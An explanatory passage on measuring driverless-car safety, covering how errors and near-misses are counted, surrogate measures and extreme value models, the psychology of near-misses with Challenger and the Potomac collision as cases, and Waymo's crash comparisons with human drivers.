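Together the lists contain 58 different errors, so an estimated 42 are on neither list. This figure is rough because there are so few matches. Chance could plausibly have produced 8 matches or 16, which would give estimated totals of 150 or 75 errors.

The method assumes that the two observers are independent, meaning that an event on one list is no more or less likely than any other event to be on the other. On the road this is often false. Both observers are likely to catch an error on a busy street at noon and to miss one on an empty street at night. The lists then overlap more than they would if the observers were independent, so the estimate is too low. In the extreme case, the city has another 100 errors on streets with no cameras or passers-by. The two lists still have 40 and 30 events, with 12 on both, so the estimate is still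 100, but the true total is 200. San Francisco's late-night stops could easily cause an underestimate of this kind.

The lists also overlap too much if one observer learns from the other. If people report errors after seeing the camera footage on the news, the number of matches might rise from 12 to 24. The estimate would then fall to 50, even though the number of errors had not changed.

Too little overlap makes the estimate too high. If most of the cameras are in the north of the city and most of the reports come from the south, only four events might appear on both lists, and the estimate would rise to 300. Poor records can also inflate the estimate, because an analyst who can't tell that a video and a phone call describe the same event will count it as two. Both lists therefore need accurate times and places.

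For the school-bus passes, the best two records to compare would be those from the bus cameras and Waymo's own monitoring. The 12 citations in the recall filing don't show what Waymo detected itself, because someone outside the company has to catch a car before it can be cited. An analyst would need to know which passes Waymo detected before anyone told it about them. If it had detected 12 of Austin's 24, its monitoring would appear to catch about half of all passes. The true number in a city without bus cameras would then be about twice the number Waymo found there, provided its monitoring worked equally well in both places.

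## Can near-misses be counted, and do they predict crashes?

Illegal passes of school buses are easy to identify because the law defines when drivers must stop. Most near-misses have no such clear definition. A robotaxi that brakes late behind another car may have come within half a second of a crash, or it may never have been in danger. To tell the difference, researchers compute surrogate safety measures from the positions and speeds of both vehicles.

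### Three ways to measure a close call

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. Required deceleration is how hard the vehicle behind must brake to avoid contact. If the vehicle behind travels at speed $v_1$, the one ahead keeps a steady speed $v_2$, and the gap is $d$, then

$$\text{TTC}=\frac{d}{v_1-v_2}, \qquad a=\frac{(v_1-v_2)^2}{2d}$$

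If a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) is 25 metres behind another travelling at 10, the gap closes at 10 metres per second and the TTC is 2.5 seconds. If the driver brakes at once, the required deceleration is $10^2/50$, or 2 m/s², which is gentle braking. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, only 10 metres remain and the car must brake at 5 m/s². After a 2-second delay it would need 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage even on a dry road.

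Time to collision (TTC) and required braking can rank the severity of events differently. A car closing at 5 metres per second on a car 7.5 metres ahead has a TTC of 1.5 seconds but needs to brake at only 1.7 m/s². A car closing at 30 metres per second from 60 metres away has a longer TTC, 2 seconds, but needs to brake at 7.5 m/s². TTC also misses some obvious dangers, such as one car following another a few metres behind at 70 mph, because TTC is infinite as long as their speeds match.

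Post-encroachment time (PET) suits vehicles whose paths cross. If the first vehicle leaves the crossing point at time $t_1$ and the second arrives there at $t_2$, then

$$\text{PET}=t_2-t_1$$

When a robotaxi turns left and an oncoming van reaches the same spot 0.8 seconds after the robotaxi leaves it, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 0.8 seconds. We can calculate this without guessing what either driver would have done. But if the van driver brakes hard and stops short of the spot, the PET will be long even though the van nearly hit the robotaxi.

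The simple TTC formula works when one car follows another but fails when vehicles turn or change lanes. Newer studies use a two-dimensional version that projects each vehicle forward at its current steering angle and acceleration, then finds the first moment the two would touch.

### How the threshold changes the count

To count near-misses, an analyst also has to choose a threshold, such as a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) explains that researchers choose it by engineering judgement, from percentiles of their data or with statistical methods. Their choice strongly affects the number and kind of events they find, according to the paper. California also had to choose a threshold, for hard braking, for its reports.

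Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, studied close encounters between vehicles at six sites, using recordings from Waymo's sensors. In the data they used to check their model, 76 encounters had a time to collision (TTC) below 0.9 seconds, 15 below 0.5 seconds and two below 0.2 seconds. The threshold also changed which sites looked dangerous. At 0.5 seconds, one San Francisco site had three near-misses and one Phoenix site had one. At 0.9 seconds, the San Francisco site had five and the Phoenix site had 14.

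*Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a critique of crash prediction, notes that many events with a time-to-collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds end safely. It concludes that surrogate measures are reliable for ranking risks but not for estimating their absolute size. The reversal between San Francisco and Phoenix suggests that even the rankings should be treated with caution.

### Extending near-misses to crashes

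A count of near-misses doesn't show how many crashes to expect. Researchers usually estimate that with extreme value theory. Hydrologists apply it to records of past floods to estimate how high a flood worse than any on record would be. Traffic researchers use it to estimate how often vehicles will come so close that they collide.

Let $X$ be minus the TTC, so that larger values are more dangerous and a crash occurs when $X$ reaches zero. The analyst keeps only the conflicts in which $X$ exceeds a threshold $u$. Mathematicians have shown that, for a high enough threshold, the amounts by which values exceed it nearly always follow a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution. Under that curve, the chance that a conflict turns out to be a crash is

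$$P(\text{crash})=\left(1-\frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale, $\sigma$, describes how far past the threshold conflicts typically go. The shape, $\xi$, describes how quickly conflicts become rarer as they get more severe. If $\xi$ is negative, there is a limit that no conflict can pass. If that limit is below zero, a crash is impossible under the fitted curve, so the bracket is negative and the formula no longer applies.

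With a threshold of −1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.3, the result depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape | Chance that a conflict is a crash | Crashes expected in 10,000 conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 150 | 67 |
| −0.05 | 1 in 320 | 32 |
| −0.10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| −0.15 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| −0.20 | None | 0 |

The near-misses are little help in choosing between these rows. With a shape of −0.10, about 107 of every 1,000 conflicts would have a TTC below 0.9 seconds, compared with about 93 for a shape of −0.15. That difference could easily arise by chance, yet the crash rates for the two shapes differ tenfold.

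In practice the analyst has to estimate both the shape and the scale of the curve. If the true shape is −0.10, the standard formula for large samples shows that the crash probability is uncertain by a factor of more than three in each direction with 1,000 independent conflicts, and by a factor of nearly 50 with 100. Both margins assume that the curve is the right one.

A threshold that is too lenient will include ordinary driving, which may follow a different curve, while one that is too strict will leave few conflicts in the data. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) proposes estimating the threshold from the data as part of the model. Analysts can also refit the curve at several thresholds and check whether its shape stays about the same.

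No choice of threshold helps if crashes happen in a different way from near-misses. Suppose attentive drivers always brake before the time to collision falls below half a second, and nearly all the recorded conflicts involve them. The fitted curve will then rule out crashes. Real crashes will come from the few drivers who never looked up, and the sample may not include any of them.

### The Waymo sensor study and its successors

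Anis and colleagues used recordings that Waymo made in 2019 and later released to researchers. Each lasts 20 seconds and has ten measurements per second. The team chose two sites each in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles and left out pedestrians and cyclists. They treated each vehicle as a circle, computed the two-dimensional TTC for every pair and kept the pairs that came within 3 seconds of a collision. That gave 422 pairs, between 45 and 108 per site. Some pairs were two human-driven cars near a Waymo, so the study describes the traffic around Waymo's cars more than how those cars drive.

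The researchers used the generalized extreme value distribution, which describes the worst value in each block of data, instead of the closely related generalized Pareto distribution. Each pair of vehicles was a block, and its lowest TTC was the worst value. They fitted the curves with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which uses data from other sites to help estimate the curve for a site with few conflicts. The most flexible version, in which the curve also varied with the vehicles' speeds and accelerations, fitted best in all three cities, improving on the simplest by 6 to 11% on a standard score.

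Waymo had removed dates and exact locations from the recordings, so the researchers could not compare their estimates with crash records. Instead, they checked whether the model could predict near-misses. Across the six sites, it predicted 83 with a time to collision below 0.9 seconds, compared with an actual count of 76. It predicted about 22 below 0.5 seconds, compared with 15, and about five below 0.2 seconds, compared with two. The relative error was largest for the events closest to a crash, which matter most for estimating crashes.

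The shape estimate for Phoenix also changed from −0.55 in the simplest model to about 0.02 once the model included the vehicles' speeds and accelerations. When I put the published average estimates for the simplest models into the study's crash formula, it gave about one crash per 2,000 conflicts in Phoenix and one per 13 in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles rate would mean about 13 crashes among 163 pairs of vehicles, but the study reports none. The flexible models may still be useful for picking out risky moments, but I would not use any of these estimates as a crash rate.

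Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, applied a similar method to 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. They modelled vehicles as rectangles, which is more accurate when cars pass at an angle, and added near-contacts with kerbs and medians. They tested whether the model could identify severe near-misses in data not used to train it, scoring it by the chance that it rates a random severe event as riskier than a random milder one. Guessing would score 0.5. The model's scores ranged from 0.75 for kerbs and medians at intersections to 0.89 for pairs of vehicles between intersections.

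Those are good scores for predicting near-misses. Miami's crash records did not give locations precisely enough to match the crashes to the recordings, so this study does not test the model against crashes either. The model again predicted too many of the most severe events.

### Checks against recorded crashes

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits the generalized Pareto distribution, an extreme value model, to conflicts from a traffic simulator and compares the predictions with actual annual crash frequency. This is a more relevant test than predicting other near-misses, but the result depends on both the simulated drivers and the extreme value model.

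A simpler check is whether places with more near-misses also have more crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) used hard braking as its measure of near-misses. The researchers, most of them at Google, compared braking data from cars using Google's navigation in California and Virginia with ten years of police-reported crashes on the same stretches of road. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many stretches as crashes did. At one busy merge between two California freeways, drivers braked hard more than 70 times as often as on the average freeway in the state, and there were more than 80 crashes in ten years.

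Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, even after the researchers allowed for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. On the usual reading of the coefficients, twice as much hard braking was associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California, so applying the Virginia ratio to California would greatly overstate the effect. The braking data came from recent months and the crash data from earlier years, so the comparison captures only risks that stay fairly constant, such as a badly designed junction.

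*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes an older comparison of only eight intersections with traffic lights. That comparison found a strong correlation between hard braking and 4.5 years of rear-end crashes, especially for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line.

These studies compare places, but safety records are used to compare fleets or drivers. Drivers brake hard and crash more often at a difficult merge, so hard braking is a good way to find such merges. If one fleet brakes hard less often than others at the same merge, it may be anticipating traffic better, or it may be failing to brake when it should.

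### What posted videos can show

*SAVeD* collects clips that people chose to post online, unlike the studies above, which recorded whatever happened in front of their sensors. Its creators used keywords such as "ADAS crash" (ADAS means advanced driver-assistance systems) to search more than 300,000 videos on YouTube and two Chinese platforms, BiliBili and Douyin. They kept 2,119 clips from over 40 countries: 1,040 crashes, 602 near-misses, and 477 errors that a driver corrected before any close call. The cars have driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise, so the clips are not evidence about driverless fleets.

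The clips are useful for learning how things go wrong. The errors include braking for no reason, missing a school zone and misreading a snow-covered road, and an engineer could turn each into a test. In the crashes, the cars began trying to avoid the collision 1.07 seconds before impact on average, while in most of the near-misses they began one to three seconds before the collision would have happened. This doesn't prove that quicker reactions would have prevented the crashes, because the hazards in the crash clips may have appeared later.

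The collection cannot show how often any of this happens, as its creators acknowledge for the error clips. It has 1.7 crashes for every near-miss, although near-misses are far more common on the road. People are more likely to post clips of a dramatic crash than of a car that stopped a little late. They may also hold back clips that embarrass them, and the creators removed footage of people being hurt. A near-miss counted only if the assisted car took evasive action, so the collection leaves out cases in which only another driver did.

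The creators also fitted extreme value curves to the TTCs in the clips. The resulting crash probability is zero for near-misses on every type of road and between 0.16% and 0.65% for crashes, even though all the crash clips end in a crash. (The published table omits the percent sign, but its other numbers are consistent only if these values are percentages.) The very low probabilities may come partly from errors in the TTCs, since software had to estimate distances from a single camera. The zeros are what one would expect from a sample that contains only cars that avoided a crash.

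### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that small events predict large ones is much older than self-driving cars. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, studied more than 75,000 reports of industrial accidents. In 1931 he proposed that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. People usually draw this as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. In 1966 Frank Bird produced a new version from 1.7 million reports, with 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that caused only damage and 600 near-misses for every serious injury.

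The triangle's ratios vary greatly. British data from the mid-1990s had 207 major injuries and 2,754 minor ones for each death, while a 1991 study of work in confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Safety managers relied on fixed ratios when they concluded that preventing minor accidents would prevent a proportionate number of serious ones. Heinrich's original files are lost, so nobody can check his figures. Bird's count of near-misses depends on workers reporting them, and they often don't.

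The lesson fails if minor and serious accidents have different causes. Anderson and Denkl reported in 2010 that deaths in the oil and gas industry had stopped falling over the previous five to eight years, although minor accidents had fallen a lot. They blamed the triangle for drawing managers' attention to common, minor risks and away from rare, deadly ones.

Road crashes show a similar split. Most of the actual contacts in Waymo's 2019 data were rear-end collisions, which are rarely fatal. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 near-misses a year. In 990, a car is moving slowly in a car park, and one such event in a million leads to a death. In the other ten, a car pulls out in front of fast traffic, and one in a thousand leads to a death. If engineers halve the car-park events, the fleet's near-misses fall by almost half, but its expected deaths fall by less than 5%. Counting near-misses separately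 by type and speed would show this difference.

### Why human ratios may not fit software

Li and colleagues cite two conditions for using near-misses in place of crashes. Near-misses and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Both conditions may hold for human drivers on some roads, but either could be false for software because it reacts and fails differently from people.

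Reaction time is one difference. *SAVeD* cites studies in which human drivers typically took 0.8 to 1.3 seconds to brake. Suppose a car is closing at 10 metres per second on another car 15 metres ahead, so the TTC is 1.5 seconds. A person who notices the danger only then and takes 1.3 seconds to react will have 2 metres left and will crash. Software that brakes after 0.3 seconds will have 12 metres left and will need to brake at only 4.2 m/s². A fleet could therefore have many conflicts with a TTC below 1.5 seconds but few crashes, although its small margins might alarm the people around it.

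Software can also go from normal driving to a crash without a near-miss. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, it will drive on without braking or swerving. The fault may never have caused a close call before, because the software gives plenty of room to every pedestrian it does detect. Pony.ai's 2021 crash, which followed a diagnostic error, was similarly sudden.

A company that counts near-misses with its cars' own sensors can also overlook those involving pedestrians the software did not detect. The log has no position for such a pedestrian, so the company cannot compute a time to collision. Even if the car misses the person by a few centimetres, the log will show no one there. Roadside cameras, or a later review of the raw sensor data with different software, could find some of these events.

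The invented figures below show how misleading a human crash-to-conflict ratio could be. Each row covers the same number of miles, and human drivers have one crash per 1,000 conflicts.

| | Conflicts | Crashes predicted from the human ratio | Actual crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Fleet A, which reacts fast and leaves small gaps | 20,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Fleet B, which leaves large gaps but sometimes fails to detect people | 2,000 | 2 | 17 |

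By its near-misses, Fleet A looks twice as dangerous as human drivers and Fleet B looks five times safer. The crashes show the reverse.

A company with a large enough fleet can estimate the ratio of near-misses to crashes from its own cars. It could test the ratio by using one year's near-misses and minor crashes to predict the next year's crashes of each type, and publishing the prediction in advance. If it predicted 40 crashes and had 45, the ratio would have passed. If it had 80, the ratio would be wrong or the software would have changed. None of the studies above has done this for a driverless fleet. Passing the test for minor crashes would not validate the method for deaths, which may have other causes and are still too rare to check.

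## Why do people take a near-miss as a sign of safety?

A company can record every near-miss and still learn the wrong lesson. Because a near-miss ends without harm, a manager may count it as a success and feel safer doing the same thing again.

### The near-miss experiments

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure partly by chance, depending on the version of the story. Participants rated the manager about the same for a near-miss as for a success, and significantly lower for a failure.

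Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near-misses change people's choices. In one experiment, participants planned the daily operations of a Mars rover, using estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. Everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about near-misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

They felt less at risk, though they did not necessarily think that failure had become less probable. This matters because someone who lowers their estimate of the probability may be learning from the evidence, rightly or wrongly, but that can't justify a bigger gamble by someone whose estimate hasn't changed.

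*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports the same effect in a more familiar setting. People who learned of an earlier near-miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. A second study found a similar effect on evacuation decisions.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near-miss. Its scenarios included a cruise, an oil rig in the path of a storm and a household facing a hurricane. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin counted an event as a near-miss only if its good outcome depended on chance, so a crash that a safety driver prevented at the last second would not qualify.

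People who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risk the next time. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls the first kind of near-miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". After a storm, for example, a homeowner might say "the house held", or notice that a falling tree missed the bedroom by a metre. Dillon thinks the second reading encourages people to protect themselves by making the possible harm more vivid, without changing how likely they think it is.

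The same three researchers ran most of the direct experiments on how people react to near-misses, and no independent team appears to have published an exact replication. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for safety professionals, therefore overstates the evidence when it calls the research "unequivocal" that people find near-misses more reassuring than alarming. *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes* (Meyer, 2012) reports two experiments in which people had money at stake when deciding how much to invest in hurricane protection, but these were not replications of the near-miss studies.

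Evidence from real events is mixed. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after people there had evacuated, and Hurricane Fran threatened the state later that year. Dillon cites a study by Dow and Cutter, which found that the needless evacuation for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to evacuate for Fran.

Managers may also be able to change how staff interpret near-misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was more likely to recognise near-misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. This is a correlation, so the cause may be something else that changed along with the leaders' message.

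### When reassurance is justified

A homeowner has good reason to trust a circuit breaker more after it trips and prevents a fire, but not after the wiring sparks and happens to miss the curtains. Both events end without a fire, so the owner can't tell from the outcome alone which lesson to draw.

Suppose a robotaxi has a backup brake that should stop it when the main software fails to see a cyclist. Its engineers think the brake is equally likely to be good (it works 99% of the time) or poor (it works 50% of the time). When the brake fails, the cyclist still escapes nine times in ten, by swerving or because there happens to be room. One day the software fails to see a cyclist, and nobody is hurt.

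With a good brake, the chance of avoiding a crash is $0.99+0.01\times0.9$, or 99.9%. With a poor one it is $0.5+0.5\times0.9$, or 95%. If the engineers know only that there was no crash, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{good brake}\mid\text{no crash})=\frac{0.5\times0.999}{0.5\times0.999+0.5\times0.95}\approx0.51$$

Their confidence in the brake should therefore barely change. If the car's log shows why the cyclist escaped, they can learn much more.

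| What the engineers know | Chance that the brake is good | Chance of a crash the next time the software misses a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 2.6% |
| There was no crash | 51% | 2.5% |
| The brake worked | 66% | 1.7% |
| The brake failed and the cyclist escaped by luck | 2% | 4.9% |

It is a mistake to treat a lucky escape as if the brake had worked. If the brake did work, engineers can reasonably feel somewhat reassured about it. If it failed, they should think a crash almost twice as likely as before, even though nobody was hurt.

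The difference grows with repeated events. After ten logged events in which the brake worked every time, the chance that it is good rises to 99.9%, but after ten escapes with no record of the cause, it rises only to 62%. Even the ten successes are little evidence of how the brake would perform at speeds or in weather in which it has not yet had to work.

A successful brake can also be evidence that the rest of the car is less safe than engineers thought, because each time the brake works, the main software has missed another cyclist. Suppose the engineers see the brake work once and lower their estimate of the crash risk per missed cyclist by about a third. If they also discover that the software misses cyclists twice as often as they had thought, their estimate of crashes per mile should rise by about 37%.

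### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings on boosters from earlier flights since 1981.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, came to accept this damage. The original design did not allow for it, but when it first appeared, engineers investigated, concluded that the seal still had a safety margin, and judged the risk acceptable. Similar damage on a later flight seemed normal because it fell within their experience. When they found worse damage, they analysed it and widened the range they would accept.

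Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which a group gradually comes to treat a departure from its own standards as normal. In her account, managers mostly followed the safety rules, and each decision looked reasonable in light of the one before. She rejected the popular view that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

A damaged O-ring that still sealed the joint showed that the joint could tolerate some damage, but also that it was not working as designed. The engineers had reason to believe there was a safety margin, since they had run tests and done calculations as well as counting safe flights. But each safe return made the next departure from the design easier to accept.

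The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold might keep the O-rings from sealing. The forecast was much colder than for any previous launch. The discussion of past flights focused on those with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather, so the link with temperature looked weak. As with Wald's bombers, the comparison left out essential cases, in this instance the flights without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included them. All four launches at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

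### Failures that don't count as failures

Koopman describes a related mistake in *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety*. A company argues that its system has proved safe because it has never failed in use, but leaves out the failures that did happen. People often don't report minor faults because reporting takes effort and the system kept working. Backup systems add to the problem by making most faults harmless.

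Suppose a fleet's main sensor cuts out 200 times a year and a second sensor takes over 999 times out of 1,000. The fleet has an 82% chance of getting through a year without any car losing both sensors. If the company counts only the loss of both as a failure, it will probably report no failures. Its engineers might then use the same main sensor in a cheaper car without the backup, because it had "never failed". In that car, each of the 200 faults would leave the software without a working sensor.

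The company could fairly reply that a backup exists to make faults harmless, and that 200 successful takeovers are good evidence that it works. But the company can use this evidence only if it counts the 200 faults. The count would also show any increase in main sensor faults, even if the backup had never failed.

Waymo's claim that its cars could still avoid people while passing school buses needs the same kind of record. Passes in which a car slowed or stopped for a child would support the claim, but passes with no child in the way would not.

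### The collision near Washington

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), shows that airliners and helicopters had been coming close to each other there for years.

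| Event near the airport | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically (included above) | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Pilots' reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
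| Automated alerts sent to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for review | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 |

Not all of the 15,214 encounters were near-misses. The radar data don't show whether the pilots could see each other and were keeping a safe distance. Controllers near the airport relied heavily on visual separation, in which one pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it.

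The NTSB found that visual separation had gradually become the normal way of keeping helicopters and airliners apart near Reagan National Airport (DCA). Its chairwoman told Congress that the practice's repeated success had made it harder for a busy controller to notice when it wasn't working (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). On the night of the collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported having the airliner in sight, but the NTSB concluded that the crew had not positively identified it.

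The record was much weaker evidence that visual separation was safe than it may have seemed. By the 3/n rule, 15,214 encounters without a collision rule out only a risk above about one in 5,000 per encounter. At 390 encounters a month, a risk of one in 5,000 would mean a collision about every 13 months.

The layout of the airspace was a clearer warning. A helicopter flying at the 200-foot limit above the river's eastern bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent to runway 33. The gap shrank if the helicopter flew further out over the river. In radar data from the 13 months up to the accident, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights through that part of the route exceeded the limit at least once.

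Some people did treat the near-misses as warnings. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. In response, controllers in the airport tower formed a working group, which proposed moving or eliminating that section of the helicopter route. In later years the group again recommended moving it, but the FAA did not adopt the recommendations. The FAA also refused to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, saying that the term applied to ground movements.

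False reassurance explains only part of what went wrong. The FAA had the radar data but had not used them to track how often helicopters came close to airliners. The airline had no access to those data. The Army had no near-miss reports for the area, although its pilots could file them. It also did not analyse flight data that would have shown its helicopters exceeding the altitude limit. FAA staff reviewed the automated alerts but classified none of the 874 as a near mid-air collision. The NTSB says the staff focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule, and a close encounter can happen without anyone breaking one.

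One indicator made the airport look safer than average. When two aircraft are in danger of colliding, an airliner's collision-avoidance system can tell the pilots to climb or descend. It did so 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near Washington, compared with 21.7 nationwide. But the system does not give these instructions below 900 feet during a descent, and the fatal collision happened at about 278 feet. The indicator therefore missed encounters in the last part of the approach, where the helicopter route was most dangerous.

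Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. The NTSB examined Washington's near-misses in detail because two aircraft had collided there, and other airports may have similar numbers of near-misses without a collision. But the controllers made their proposals years before the accident, without the benefit of hindsight. The FAA removed that section of the route from its helicopter charts on March 14, 2025, about six weeks after the collision.

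## Do the omissions overturn the finding that driverless cars crash less?

The omissions don't overturn the finding for Waymo, whose cars have so many fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers that no known omission is large enough to explain the difference. Waymo's record is still too short to settle whether the same is true of deaths, and most other companies don't publish enough mileage data to compare their cars with human drivers.

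### Two studies of one fleet

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Waymo has since extended its figures to 271.3 million miles, through the end of June. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentages and the number of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes. The intervals do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

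| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash files and state mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It weights each area by how much its own cars drive there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It counts an injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault.

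Waymo's own staff do this research. Peer-reviewed journals have published their methods, most recently in a paper covering 56.7 million miles, and the company now applies them to newer data.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, paid for its own study, in which Teoh and colleagues found the 68% lower crash rate mentioned earlier. That figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles and has an interval of 60% to 75%. Fourteen of the crashes were known to have injured someone, which puts the injury rate 81% below the human one, with an interval of 68% to 89%. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes.

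The two studies are not fully independent, because Teoh and colleagues took their mileage from Waymo's 56.7-million-mile paper and their crashes from reports that Waymo had filed. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the institute's result validates Waymo's paper, which found 79% fewer injury crashes. The agreement is good evidence that Waymo's choice of method did not create the result, but it does not come from a second sample of driving.

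According to Axios, Waymo also says its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That fits serious injuries, where the human rate is about 19 times Waymo's, but not all injuries, where it is 5.6 times, or the institute's police-reportable crashes, where it is about three times.

### Crashes missing from the human record

Some human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police, including about a third of those with injuries. Unless researchers correct for these missing crashes, human drivers look safer relative to Waymo than they are. Some drivers don't report crashes because they want to avoid higher insurance premiums, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

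Waymo corrects its injury benchmark by assuming that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes shrinks from 82% to 74%. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so if any of those crashes are missing from police files, the true reductions are larger than the table shows.

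Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported human crashes by removing minor incidents from Waymo's side. Of 372 driverless Waymo incidents, they kept the 64 that a reasonable person might have reported. Adding the missing human crashes as well would correct for the same problem twice.

The researchers' result depends heavily on which incidents they count. Counting all 372 gives Waymo a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate of 4.1. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were confident about gives a rate 88% below the human one. The first comparison is unfair because it includes Waymo's minor scrapes.

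Police involvement provides a rough check on the researchers' judgement. The federal reports mention some police involvement in about 180 of the 736 incidents across all companies, and the researchers classified 159 as reportable. Their total seems about right, although the two sets of incidents don't fully match.

### Crashes missing from Waymo's record

Crashes missing from Waymo's own count would make its cars look safer than they are. The federal rule requires the company to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. Even against the uncorrected benchmark, Waymo's cars would be as dangerous as human drivers only if the company had left out more than 500 injury crashes. Cruise's incomplete report about the pedestrian its car dragged shows that a company can mislead a regulator about one crash, but hiding 500 would be much harder because injured people call the police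 and make insurance claims.

Insurance claims are a useful check because people outside Waymo file them. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. It also found 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, so having newer cars explains little of the difference. Waymo took part in the study, but the claims did not depend on its staff deciding what counted as a crash.

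The figure for serious injuries is more fragile. Waymo requests the police report if it described an injury as serious or fatal in its first federal filing. It then counts the crash if the police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. This could miss a crash if Waymo first described the injury as moderate or had not received the police report. The human benchmark has no such filter because it uses the police classification throughout.

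We can estimate how much this might matter. In Waymo's benchmark, serious or fatal crashes are about 8% as common as all police-reported injury crashes. If 8% of Waymo's 183 injury crashes had been serious or fatal, it would have had 15 such crashes instead of three, and the reduction from the benchmark would be 74% instead of 95%.

Waymo also leaves cities out of its combined figures until its cars have driven enough there, which could hide a poor early record in a new city. In September 2025 the omitted cities were Atlanta and Mountain View. Waymo (2025) listed no reported crashes in Atlanta and two in Mountain View, both with only property damage. Including these cities would have slightly lowered its injury rate.

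### Roads, weather and darkness

Both studies leave freeways out on both sides, so their results apply only to other roads.

Matching a benchmark to ordinary streets is harder. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, from an area that includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Adding Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises the lower figure only to 1.87. Most of the remaining gap is probably because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its cars drive.

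Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark and 64% below the corrected figure for the wider area. Waymo's benchmark is probably the better match, but the reduction is still large for someone who distrusts the weighting and uses the wider area instead.

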